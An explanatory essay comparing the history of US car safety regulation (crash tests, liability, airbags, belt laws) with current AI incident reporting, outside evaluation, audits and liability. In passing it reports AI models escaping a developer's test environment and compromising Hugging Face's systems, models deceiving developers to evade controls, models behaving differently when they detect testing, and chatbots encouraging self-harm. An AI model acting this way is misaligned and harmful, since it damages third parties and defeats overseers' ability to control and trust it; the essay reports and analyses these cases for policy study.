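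Both depend on journalists, so they record the events that make news, such as a faked video of a politician. If a man takes bad medical advice from a chatbot and falls ill at home, probably nobody will write it down, and his doctor may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A car crash leaves wreckage and usually brings the police, who file a report whether or not the manufacturer wants one. Many harms from AI leave nothing comparable to investigate. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, the share of failures that people trace may be close to zero for whole classes of fault.

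Even a reported case is often hard to use. A news story may name ChatGPT but omit the version, the tools it could use or the safeguards active at the time. Kahane could not have done his study if the police had recorded only the make of each vehicle.

Legislators have begun to require incident reports from developers themselves. The main laws differ in what they cover:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
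|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; injury or death after loss of control or tampering with or theft of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
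| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice for these models sets fixed periods for "undue delay". A developer that follows the code sends a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

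These deadlines are all much shorter than carmakers' deadlines, but carmakers must report far more. The early-warning rule collects thousands of warranty claims and complaints because small problems often come before deaths. California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Lesser harms count only in a few situations, such as when a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt.

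In 2026, models got out of OpenAI's test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. No injuries have been disclosed. A regulator would want to know about a near miss like this, but on a plain reading, California's law would require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The definitions also differ. Suppose a teenager dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm. In Europe, that could count as a serious incident if the developer thinks it reasonably likely that the model contributed. In California, it would generally not count, because the developer had not lost control of the model and only one person died. Adding the European and Californian reports together would therefore not give a meaningful total.

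In each case the developer must notice the event and judge whether it qualifies. Members of the public can also send reports to California's office, but they cannot see what happened inside the company. The public will learn little from the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

### Why a count needs exposure

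None of these laws requires developers to report how much people use each model alongside the incidents. Car safety statistics routinely include the equivalent figure, miles driven. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reported NHTSA's estimates that deaths fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026, from 17,175 to 16,750, while miles driven rose by 0.8%, so the rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. The gap between the fall in deaths and the fall in the death rate is much larger over longer periods. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, noted that 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks in 1960 and 21,696 in 2012. Deaths fell by 23%, but Americans drove four times as far in 2012, so the rate per mile fell by 81%.

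Now try the same with AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Whether AI became more dangerous depends on two figures that nobody has, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents recorded

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If all use of AI also tripled, and the database caught the same share of incidents in both years, the rate of incidents per use fell by 48%. If use grew by only a quarter, the rate rose by 25%. If use tripled but the share recorded fell to a third of its earlier level, perhaps because the editors could not keep up, the rate rose by 56%. The count of 233 is compatible with all three, so it does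 not show whether AI is getting safer or more dangerous.

The unit of use is also hard to choose, and people still argue about it for cars. Robertson objected to deaths per mile because the rate can fall simply because people drive more. He cited a comparison with measuring cancer deaths per cigarette smoked, and preferred deaths per head of population. Deaths per mile are better for judging whether cars and roads are becoming safer to use, while deaths per person show how much harm a society suffers from driving. The choice is harder for AI, because a short chat and an agent working unsupervised all night both count as one session. A developer could report a falling rate of harm per session while the harm per hour of work rose.

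Developers could supply much of what is missing. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. To get that figure, OpenAI had to define a type of event, search its records for it and divide by the number of users. Those are most of the steps needed to calculate a rate of harm. But the figure describes what users wrote, and OpenAI cannot tell from its logs what happened to them afterwards. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate or repeat it for other companies' models.

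Developers have a good reason to keep the logs closed, since they are full of private conversations. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold totals. NHTSA learns how many cars of each model a company has built without learning who drives them. An AI developer could likewise report hours of use and numbers of complaints for each version of a model without showing anyone a conversation.

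## Independent tests, investigators and lawsuits

Crash records could show that people were dying in a particular car, but they seldom showed why and gave its maker little reason to pay for a fix. Government testers, insurers and injured people's lawyers provided much of the explanation and pressure. They did not need the maker's consent, because anyone can buy a car and crash it, and a court can order a company to hand over its files. Outside examiners of AI mostly need the developer's permission to do their work.

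### Crash tests for buyers

In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, under a 1972 law meant to help buyers compare cars. The barrier test in the safety standards was at 30 miles per hour. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the faster test involved 36% more energy. A car that did badly in the faster test could stay on sale. NHTSA at first published the readings from the crash-test dummies, which few buyers could interpret, and switched to ratings of one to five stars in the 1990s.

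Ratings work only if buyers care about safety or carmakers fear embarrassment. Lawmakers in 1966 assumed that safety did not sell, but Mashaw and Harfst conclude that at least some forms of it now do.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, started its crash ratings in 1995. Insurers pay for repairs, hospital bills and injury claims, so they save money when cars protect people better. Nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers bear part of the cost of most serious crashes. It makes sense for them to fund the tests jointly, because one insurer testing alone would bear the whole cost while its rivals shared the benefit. An affiliated institute pools their claims by make and model. IIHS also buys its test cars from dealers, so carmakers cannot send it specially prepared ones.

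In the first IIHS test, 40% of the car's front struck the barrier. Most cars scored poor or marginal when the test began, and IIHS reports that all cars now score good. But people kept dying in frontal crashes in cars with good ratings, so researchers looked at what those crashes had in common. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars, only the front corner had hit something, such as a tree, a pole or another vehicle. An impact there can miss the frame rails, the long beams that absorb much of the energy in other frontal crashes, and push the wheel and bodywork into the driver's space.

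IIHS added a test of this kind of crash in 2012. A quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Engineers grade the car on how far the structure intrudes on the driver, what the dummy's sensors record, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement. About 10% of the first vehicles scored good and 40% scored poor. Carmakers responded by stiffening the passenger compartment and adding structures outside the frame rails, which absorb energy or push the car sideways off the obstacle. Some also extended their side airbags forwards. By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested scored good, although no regulation required these changes.

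IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) examines whether the redesigns saved lives. The researchers divided driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 by the number of drivers involved, adjusting for differences in drivers and in vehicle type and weight.

| Rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor rating |
|---|---|
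| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (possibly chance) |

The 12% reduction is modest, but it covers all frontal crashes because corner impacts could not be identified separately in the federal data. If corner impacts caused a quarter of the deaths and the redesigns helped only in those crashes, the risk of dying in a corner impact fell by nearly half. Newer designs may also have had other improvements that account for part of the difference.

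The test also showed how narrowly makers can respond to a score. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. IIHS then began rating that side as well, and nearly all vehicles now do well on both. The fix spread because testers kept studying who was still dying in crashes and added a test to address those deaths.

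### Liability for how a car crashes

Until the late 1960s carmakers could argue that the law held them responsible only for faults that caused crashes. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966, reasoning that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions. Two years later, in Larsen v. General Motors, another appeals court rejected it. Erling Larsen had been in a head-on crash in a Chevrolet Corvair, whose solid steering shaft began ahead of the front tires. The impact drove the shaft back into his head. He claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

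The court let him take the claim to trial. It held that because collisions are a foreseeable result of ordinary driving, a maker must take reasonable care that its design does not expose people to unreasonable risk in a collision. The maker is liable only for the additional injury the design causes. Most American courts came to accept this rule, known as crashworthiness, so companies could no longer treat injuries inside a crashing car as the driver's responsibility alone.

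The best-known lawsuit over a carmaker's responsibility for design involved the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear impact could rupture it. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. At trial his lawyers relied on Ford's tests, in which prototypes had leaked fuel after fairly slow impacts, and on evidence that fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

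Ford also stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that steady bad publicity had angered people so much that Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles to escape local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company.

Much of the anger came from a Ford memo that Mother Jones magazine had publicised. The memo valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, a total of $49.5 million. It compared this with the cost of modifying 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each, about $137 million. Readers concluded that Ford had chosen to let Pinto owners burn and settle with their families because that was cheaper than fixing the cars.

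Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in a 1991 article that this account of the memo is wrong. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo was about rollovers in American vehicles generally, whereas the Pinto's problem was rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for regulators and used a value for human life because the regulators did. The memo did not consider lawsuits. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although it did worse than average in fires after rear-end crashes.

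Ford's prototypes did leak and cheap remedies did exist, so Schwartz's correction does not clear the company. But it shows that a lawsuit is a poor guide to which dangers are largest. Lawyers, juries and journalists respond to vivid cases and damning documents, which don't show how a car's risk compares with that of other cars.

Lawsuits are better at revealing what a company knew. A regulator watching thousands of models looks for patterns in reports, while a lawyer with one badly injured client can spend years on a single part, question engineers under oath and demand their files. One such lawsuit exposed the defect in General Motors ignition switches that NHTSA had missed.

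Most such cases end in a settlement, often on condition that the documents stay secret. Firestone settled claims over its tires this way in the 1990s, years before the public knew of the danger. A company can pay the victim more in exchange for secrecy, but the secrecy harms later victims. A federal court in South Carolina restricted sealed settlements in 2002, and in 2016 NHTSA urged lawyers and judges to let the agency see information about defects even when they keep it from everyone else.

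### Examiners who need an invitation

The nearest AI equivalent to a crash tester is an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do and how they might escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write before answering. METR stated that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

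The terms can be tighter than that. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. IIHS crash ratings would have little credibility if Ford's press office had to approve them.

Investigation after an incident also depends on the company. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models first misbehaved at least a week before OpenAI discovered that they were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and OpenAI brought it in to examine this one. OpenAI and two outside firms published technical reports in August, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that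 OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and selected road crashes in the United States, can subpoena evidence, whereas METR can only request it.

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Ten days later the company set out what it wanted assessors to examine and how, including a period to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations that would work inside the company:

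| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; it may publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
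| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and controls the text of its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, decides whether to grant further access, and has barred it from publishing results on models used only inside the company. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right to explain the limits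 of an assessment as essential.

That right is useful because readers can at least see where the examiners could not look. The ban on publishing about internal models is more serious, because the public report would have to leave out results on any model kept inside the company, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still under test.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond an approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz shared the criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat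 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but credited OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors.

Even with better access, AI testers would face a problem that crash testers do not, because a car cannot detect that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects how it behaves.

Governments could, in principle, require developers to give testers access to their models. The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.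 Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023, with the developers' agreement. NHTSA has also answered to politicians, but it could buy any car and publish its safety rating.

### Audits and ratings

In an audit, unlike an evaluation, someone checks a company against a set of requirements at regular intervals. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

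Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI in September, and in December they agreed to deadlines for internal controls and to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, a harsh auditor risks losing a client. Shared standards for what an audit must cover would make lenient audits easier to spot.

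Buyers can consult a few AI ratings that resemble the star ratings for cars. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their policies and conduct, and in July 2025 it gave none of them more than a C+. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, grades models on how they respond to thousands of hazardous requests, which is closer to a crash test. Neither rating is backed by a study like the one IIHS did on driver deaths, and the public lacks the records to do one, so a better grade may reflect only better performance on the test rather than a safer product.

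### Insiders

Outsiders often learn where to look from someone inside the company. American law encourages workers in the car industry to report safety problems. It has protected those who do from retaliation since 2012, and under a 2015 law NHTSA can pay them a share of any resulting penalties. In 2021 the agency awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer whose information about engine defects had led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia.

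California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers whose work concerns the most serious safety risks. They are protected when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law offers no reward for reporting, and it does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

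That gap may matter in practice. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say exactly what the three had done.

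ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reported the researchers' account, which differed from the company's. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in after the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three researchers feared the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

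Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. A company may properly dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and some of what evaluators see would be dangerous if leaked. But even if OpenAI had its facts right, other employees now have reason to be careful with METR, and the new assessors depend on what employees are willing to tell them.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Software companies have long argued that product liability doesn't apply to them, because they provide a service or because what a program writes is speech. The first important American ruling on chatbots came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not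 for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases without disclosing the terms. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view at an early stage, and no jury examined how Character.AI had designed the app. Similar settlements kept the Firestone documents from the public.

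A lawsuit against OpenAI revives the argument in Larsen. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product in violation of its terms. General Motors had similarly argued that its cars were not intended for collisions. The court in Larsen held that a manufacturer must design for what it can foresee, and OpenAI's estimate of how many users discuss suicide makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. Causation is harder to prove than in Larsen, where a doctor could examine the wound from the steering shaft, because a suicide usually has many causes.

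European law is clearer on the first point. A 2024 directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence and, if the maker refuses, presume that the product is defective. EU countries must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

### Who loses money when AI fails

IIHS has money at stake, data about harm and freedom from the makers. Each of AI's outside bodies lacks at least one of these.

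| Body | Money at stake | Data on harm | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS (for cars) | Its funders pay the claims | Pooled claims and public crash records | Buys and tests any car |
| METR, Apollo and Transluce | None directly | What developers let them see | Own judgement, but access by consent |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Fees | The client's records | Developers choose and hire them |
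| Lawyers for victims | A share of any damages | Files that a court orders released | Strong until the case settles |
| AI insurers | They pay the claims | Few claims so far | Fairly strong, but they need clients |

AI insurers come closest to the car insurers that built a crash laboratory, and their incentive is much the same. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses caused by AI tools' mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them, so a business with safer agents should find it easier to get insurance.

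Other insurers have moved the other way. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes a harm has no reason to study how to prevent it. Caution is understandable, because insurers set prices from past claims and have few for AI, and each new model may fail in new ways. A fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas car crashes happen largely independently of one another, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year.

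Insurers that cover hacking may have the best data, since they already pay for attacks whether or not AI played a part. But they would need to know which model an attacker used, and victims can rarely tell them.

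## How evidence became binding safety rules

By the late 1950s engineers had the seat belt, a cheap way to stop crashes from throwing people out of cars. Yet in 1983 only about 14% of Americans in cars wore one. Most began wearing seat belts only after a long fight over the airbag.

### Belts that few people wore

In 1956 Ford emphasized safety in its car advertising. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to soften a blow to the chest were standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. The inference was weak, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. But the belief lasted, and carmakers seldom advertised safety in the following decade.

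The 1966 Act rested on the same belief. Congress told the new agency to base its first standards on existing ones, such as those for the government's own vehicles, and from 1968 new cars had to have seat belts. But Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, noted that fewer than 20% of occupants used them, although a number of studies had found belts highly effective. They considered two possible reasons why the market had failed: people may lack good information about the risk, and others bear some of the cost of an injury.

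NHTSA turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. Examples are airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. In the early 1970s the agency amended Standard 208, its crash protection rule, to require passive restraints in all new cars by the middle of the decade.

### The ignition interlock

Chrysler and other carmakers sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court rejected most of their objections but sent the rule back, because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough for the test to be objective. The agency issued new specifications in only about nine months. The parts of the rule that the court left in place did more damage than this delay.

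For a time, Standard 208 also let carmakers use an ignition interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed it. NHTSA had opposed it and formally decided in 1971 that a system that forces people to act is not passive. But the agency proposed the interlock as an option later that year, after President Nixon met Ford officials and the agency came under political pressure. The court's complaint about dummies did not apply to the interlock, so carmakers put it in their 1974 models.

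Drivers hated the interlock. A bag of groceries on the front seat could stop a car from starting. Drivers complained to Congress in large numbers, and in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds. Safety advocates protested that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA's later estimate that belts saved 14,570 lives in 2002, when most people wore them, makes that figure more plausible. Congress also gave itself the power to veto future rules of this kind, although the Supreme Court later found such vetoes unconstitutional.

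Carmakers had meanwhile lost interest in airbags. General Motors had planned to build a million cars with them for 1974 and 1975, then cut the figure to 150,000. It stopped after about 10,000, citing a lack of demand. Its officials later acknowledged that demand was low partly because the company had failed to promote airbags.

### From repeal to requirement

In 1977 the Carter administration issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. Congress responded by barring NHTSA from spending money to enforce Standard 208. The Reagan administration, which had promised the car industry relief from regulation, repealed the passive-restraint requirement in October 1981, before it had applied to any car. NHTSA reasoned that most carmakers would choose automatic belts, that owners could detach them, and that nobody knew how many people would leave them connected.

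State Farm, an insurer that would have paid fewer injury claims under the rule, challenged the repeal. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the repeal was arbitrary because, even if automatic belts were likely to fail, NHTSA had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

The decision made it harder to repeal a rule without good reasons, but it did little for rules NHTSA had never finished. Mashaw and Harfst write that under Reagan's appointees, officials learned that an agency is usually safe from the courts when it does nothing. One engineer told the political scientist Marissa Golden about a proposal to put child-resistant hooks in back seats, at a cost of a dollar per car. The head of NHTSA kept returning it and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents.

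In 1984, after the Supreme Court's ruling on Standard 208, transport secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints between 1986 and 1989, with extra credit for airbags. But she would cancel the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met certain criteria.

Carmakers now had a strong reason to lobby for laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Safety advocates wanted these laws too, but worded so that they would not count towards the two-thirds. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met Dole's criteria, so the passive-restraint rule also took effect. Belt use doubled almost at once, then reached nearly 80% about two decades later and 88.5% in 2015.

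Ford chose to use airbags to comply, and news reports of people walking away from bad crashes helped create demand for them. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes a crash in Virginia in March 1990, the first on record in which airbags protected the drivers of both cars. Both drivers had only minor injuries, though one had not been wearing a seat belt.

Mannering and Winston (1995) concluded from the spread of airbags that the market had worked well. Buyers became willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes, and carmakers supplied them. Buyer demand explains the growth in sales better than it explains the first airbags, which many carmakers installed because Dole's rule required some form of passive restraint. Mashaw and Harfst believe that without NHTSA's persistence the airbag industry might have disappeared before buyers learned what airbags could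 do. They also mention signs that buyers were changing before Dole acted, such as the first mass advertising by a carmaker to cite safety performance, in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

In 1991 Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags for the driver and front passenger. Carmakers already planned to put them in 90% of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year.

Mashaw and Harfst say only that the delay led to thousands of deaths. The number of lives lost when a safety feature arrives late is roughly the years of delay multiplied by the lives it saves per year once it is widespread. NHTSA estimated that airbags saved 2,473 lives in 2002. The Carter rule would have covered 1984 models, 11 years before the 1995 models, which gives about 27,000 lives. This assumes that carmakers would have installed airbags to comply, but most had planned to use cheaper automatic belts. The figure is therefore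 a better estimate of the deaths from not having airbags than of the deaths from the 1981 repeal. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, claimed in 1989 that 100,000 people could have lived, but it was counting every safety measure that one powerful congressman had opposed.

By NHTSA's figures, seat belts saved nearly six times as many lives as airbags in 2002. The most valuable result of the fight over airbags was therefore probably the belt laws, which carmakers had supported hoping to avoid airbags.

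### Airbags that killed children

An airbag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second, before the occupant's head reaches the dashboard. A baby in a rear-facing seat, or a child leaning forward, may be only a few inches away when it bursts out. Carmakers and NHTSA had known about this danger for decades, but it remained largely theoretical until the early 1990s, when carmakers began installing airbags in large numbers.

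Reports of airbag deaths were arriving by 1994. By the congressional hearings in 1997, NHTSA had linked 52 deaths to airbags, including 32 of infants and children. By May 2000 it had identified 158 deaths: 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers. Some died in minor collisions that would otherwise have hurt nobody badly. In Idaho an airbag killed a one-year-old girl in what a local newspaper called a "fender bender".

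Carmakers blamed Standard 208, which they said made them use excessively powerful airbags, and they had a point. The standard required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier. That test was sensible when few people wore belts, but by the mid-1990s most did, and an airbag strong enough to stop an unbelted man could kill a child. NHTSA replied that the standard had always left carmakers free to design airbags that were safer for small people. But the standard had not required such designs, and most carmakers had not adopted them.

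In 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a milder test, in which a sled imitates the deceleration of a crash, and they installed less powerful airbags in most of their 1998 and 1999 models. NHTSA also let some owners fit switches to turn the passenger airbag off, and safety campaigns urged parents to put children in the back. NHTSA later found that the redesign had made airbags much less dangerous to children without a measurable loss of protection for adults. In 1998 Congress went further and required airbags that protect people of different sizes in all new cars by September 2006. Kahane lists two ways to do this: a system that automatically keeps the airbag from inflating, and an airbag that inflates with little risk to someone close to it.

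NHTSA had found by May 2000 that airbags had killed 158 people, and it estimated that they saved about 15 times as many in 2002 alone. But most of the people saved were adults, while most of those killed were children, whose parents had little choice about passenger airbags once nearly every new car had one. A member of Congress concluded that lawmakers should be cautious about forcing new technology on people before understanding its consequences. That is a fair criticism of the 1991 mandate, which required passenger airbags in all new cars when there was still little experience with them. The episode is also one of the better examples of learning from use. Investigators counted the deaths and worked out how they happened, and NHTSA and the carmakers then changed the test and the airbags.

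General Motors built only 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s, too few to reveal much about a danger as rare as passenger airbags killing children. If it had built a million, investigators might have seen the pattern while most children still rode in cars without passenger airbags.

### Proof from the road

Carmakers fought standards in the courts, in Congress and through the White House. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told a Senate hearing that an industry executive had once explained that companies opposed even minor proposals in order to "tie [NHTSA] up in so many little things" that it would never reach the big ones.

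The law let companies challenge a safety standard in court as soon as NHTSA issued it, before anyone had tried to comply. Judges then asked for evidence from real driving that the required equipment was practicable. A technology-forcing standard requires equipment that few cars have, so NHTSA had little such evidence to offer. When a court struck the standard down, carmakers had no reason to install the equipment, so the evidence did not appear later either. NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. It lost on both of its most ambitious rules, passive restraints and antilock brakes for trucks. By 1991, when Congress told NHTSA to try again on truck brakes, Europe and Japan already required antilock brakes on all heavy trucks.

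The judges had some reason for caution. In the truck case they had reports of new braking systems failing on the road, and the airbag deaths later showed what can happen when equipment comes into wide use before people understand its effects. But the judges put the whole burden of proof on the regulator and left it no way to collect the evidence. A court could have let NHTSA apply the rule to a small share of new vehicles first and extend it if the results were good.

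John Dingell, a Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversaw NHTSA and whose district included Ford's headquarters, was the chief obstacle in Congress for most of the 1980s and early 1990s. He supported strong environmental and health laws but blocked almost every bill that would have made NHTSA issue safety rules. The Reagan White House also required detailed cost-benefit studies for new rules while it cut the staff who could do them. Nearly a third of NHTSA's professional staff left, and its annual budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988.

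### Whether NHTSA retreated

Mashaw and Harfst argue that these defeats changed how NHTSA regulated. It first shifted its effort from standards to recalls. When it returned to making major rules after 2002, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. Their main example is electronic stability control. When NHTSA required it in 2007, 29% of 2006 models already had it, carmakers planned to install it in 71% of 2011 models, and 98% of existing systems met the new standard. Extrapolating from this trend, Mashaw and Harfst estimate that even without the rule, every new car would have had stability control by some point between 2012 and 2015.

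Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, told a Senate subcommittee that the claim that court defeats made NHTSA retreat "does not bear the weight of scrutiny". He agreed that NHTSA's output had dropped, from an average of 49 final rules a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade, but the timing did not fit that explanation. NHTSA's worst run of court defeats came in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than its average for the four years before 1972. New proposals rose above their 1972 level in 1974 and fell steeply only after Congress banned the interlock that October.

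He suggested other causes. A new agency has to write rules for every part of a car, and later it mostly revises them. Public support had weakened, and NHTSA's budget for operations and research had shrunk since 1972. In 1976 the staff of a House committee looked into delays at NHTSA. They blamed the difficulty of the issues, weak public support, industry resistance, demands for economic analysis and "political interference", but did not mention the courts.

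Mashaw and Harfst answered Coglianese directly in their 2017 history. Much of the disagreement is over how to read the same facts.

| Coglianese's evidence | Mashaw and Harfst's reading |
|---|---|
| NHTSA went on issuing rules at a high rate for four years after its 1972 defeats | The agency changed course slowly, and by 1978 lawyers and policy analysts had taken control of rulemaking from engineers |
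| NHTSA won outright in 61% of 23 court cases, and courts ruled on only about 2% of its rules | Later rules asked so little that companies had no reason to sue; in 30 years no major carmaker did |
| Standards added an average of $760 to the cost of a car in 1991–2001, against $268 in 1968–78 | About 98% of the cost in 2001 came from standards in force by 1974 or from upgrades to two of them |
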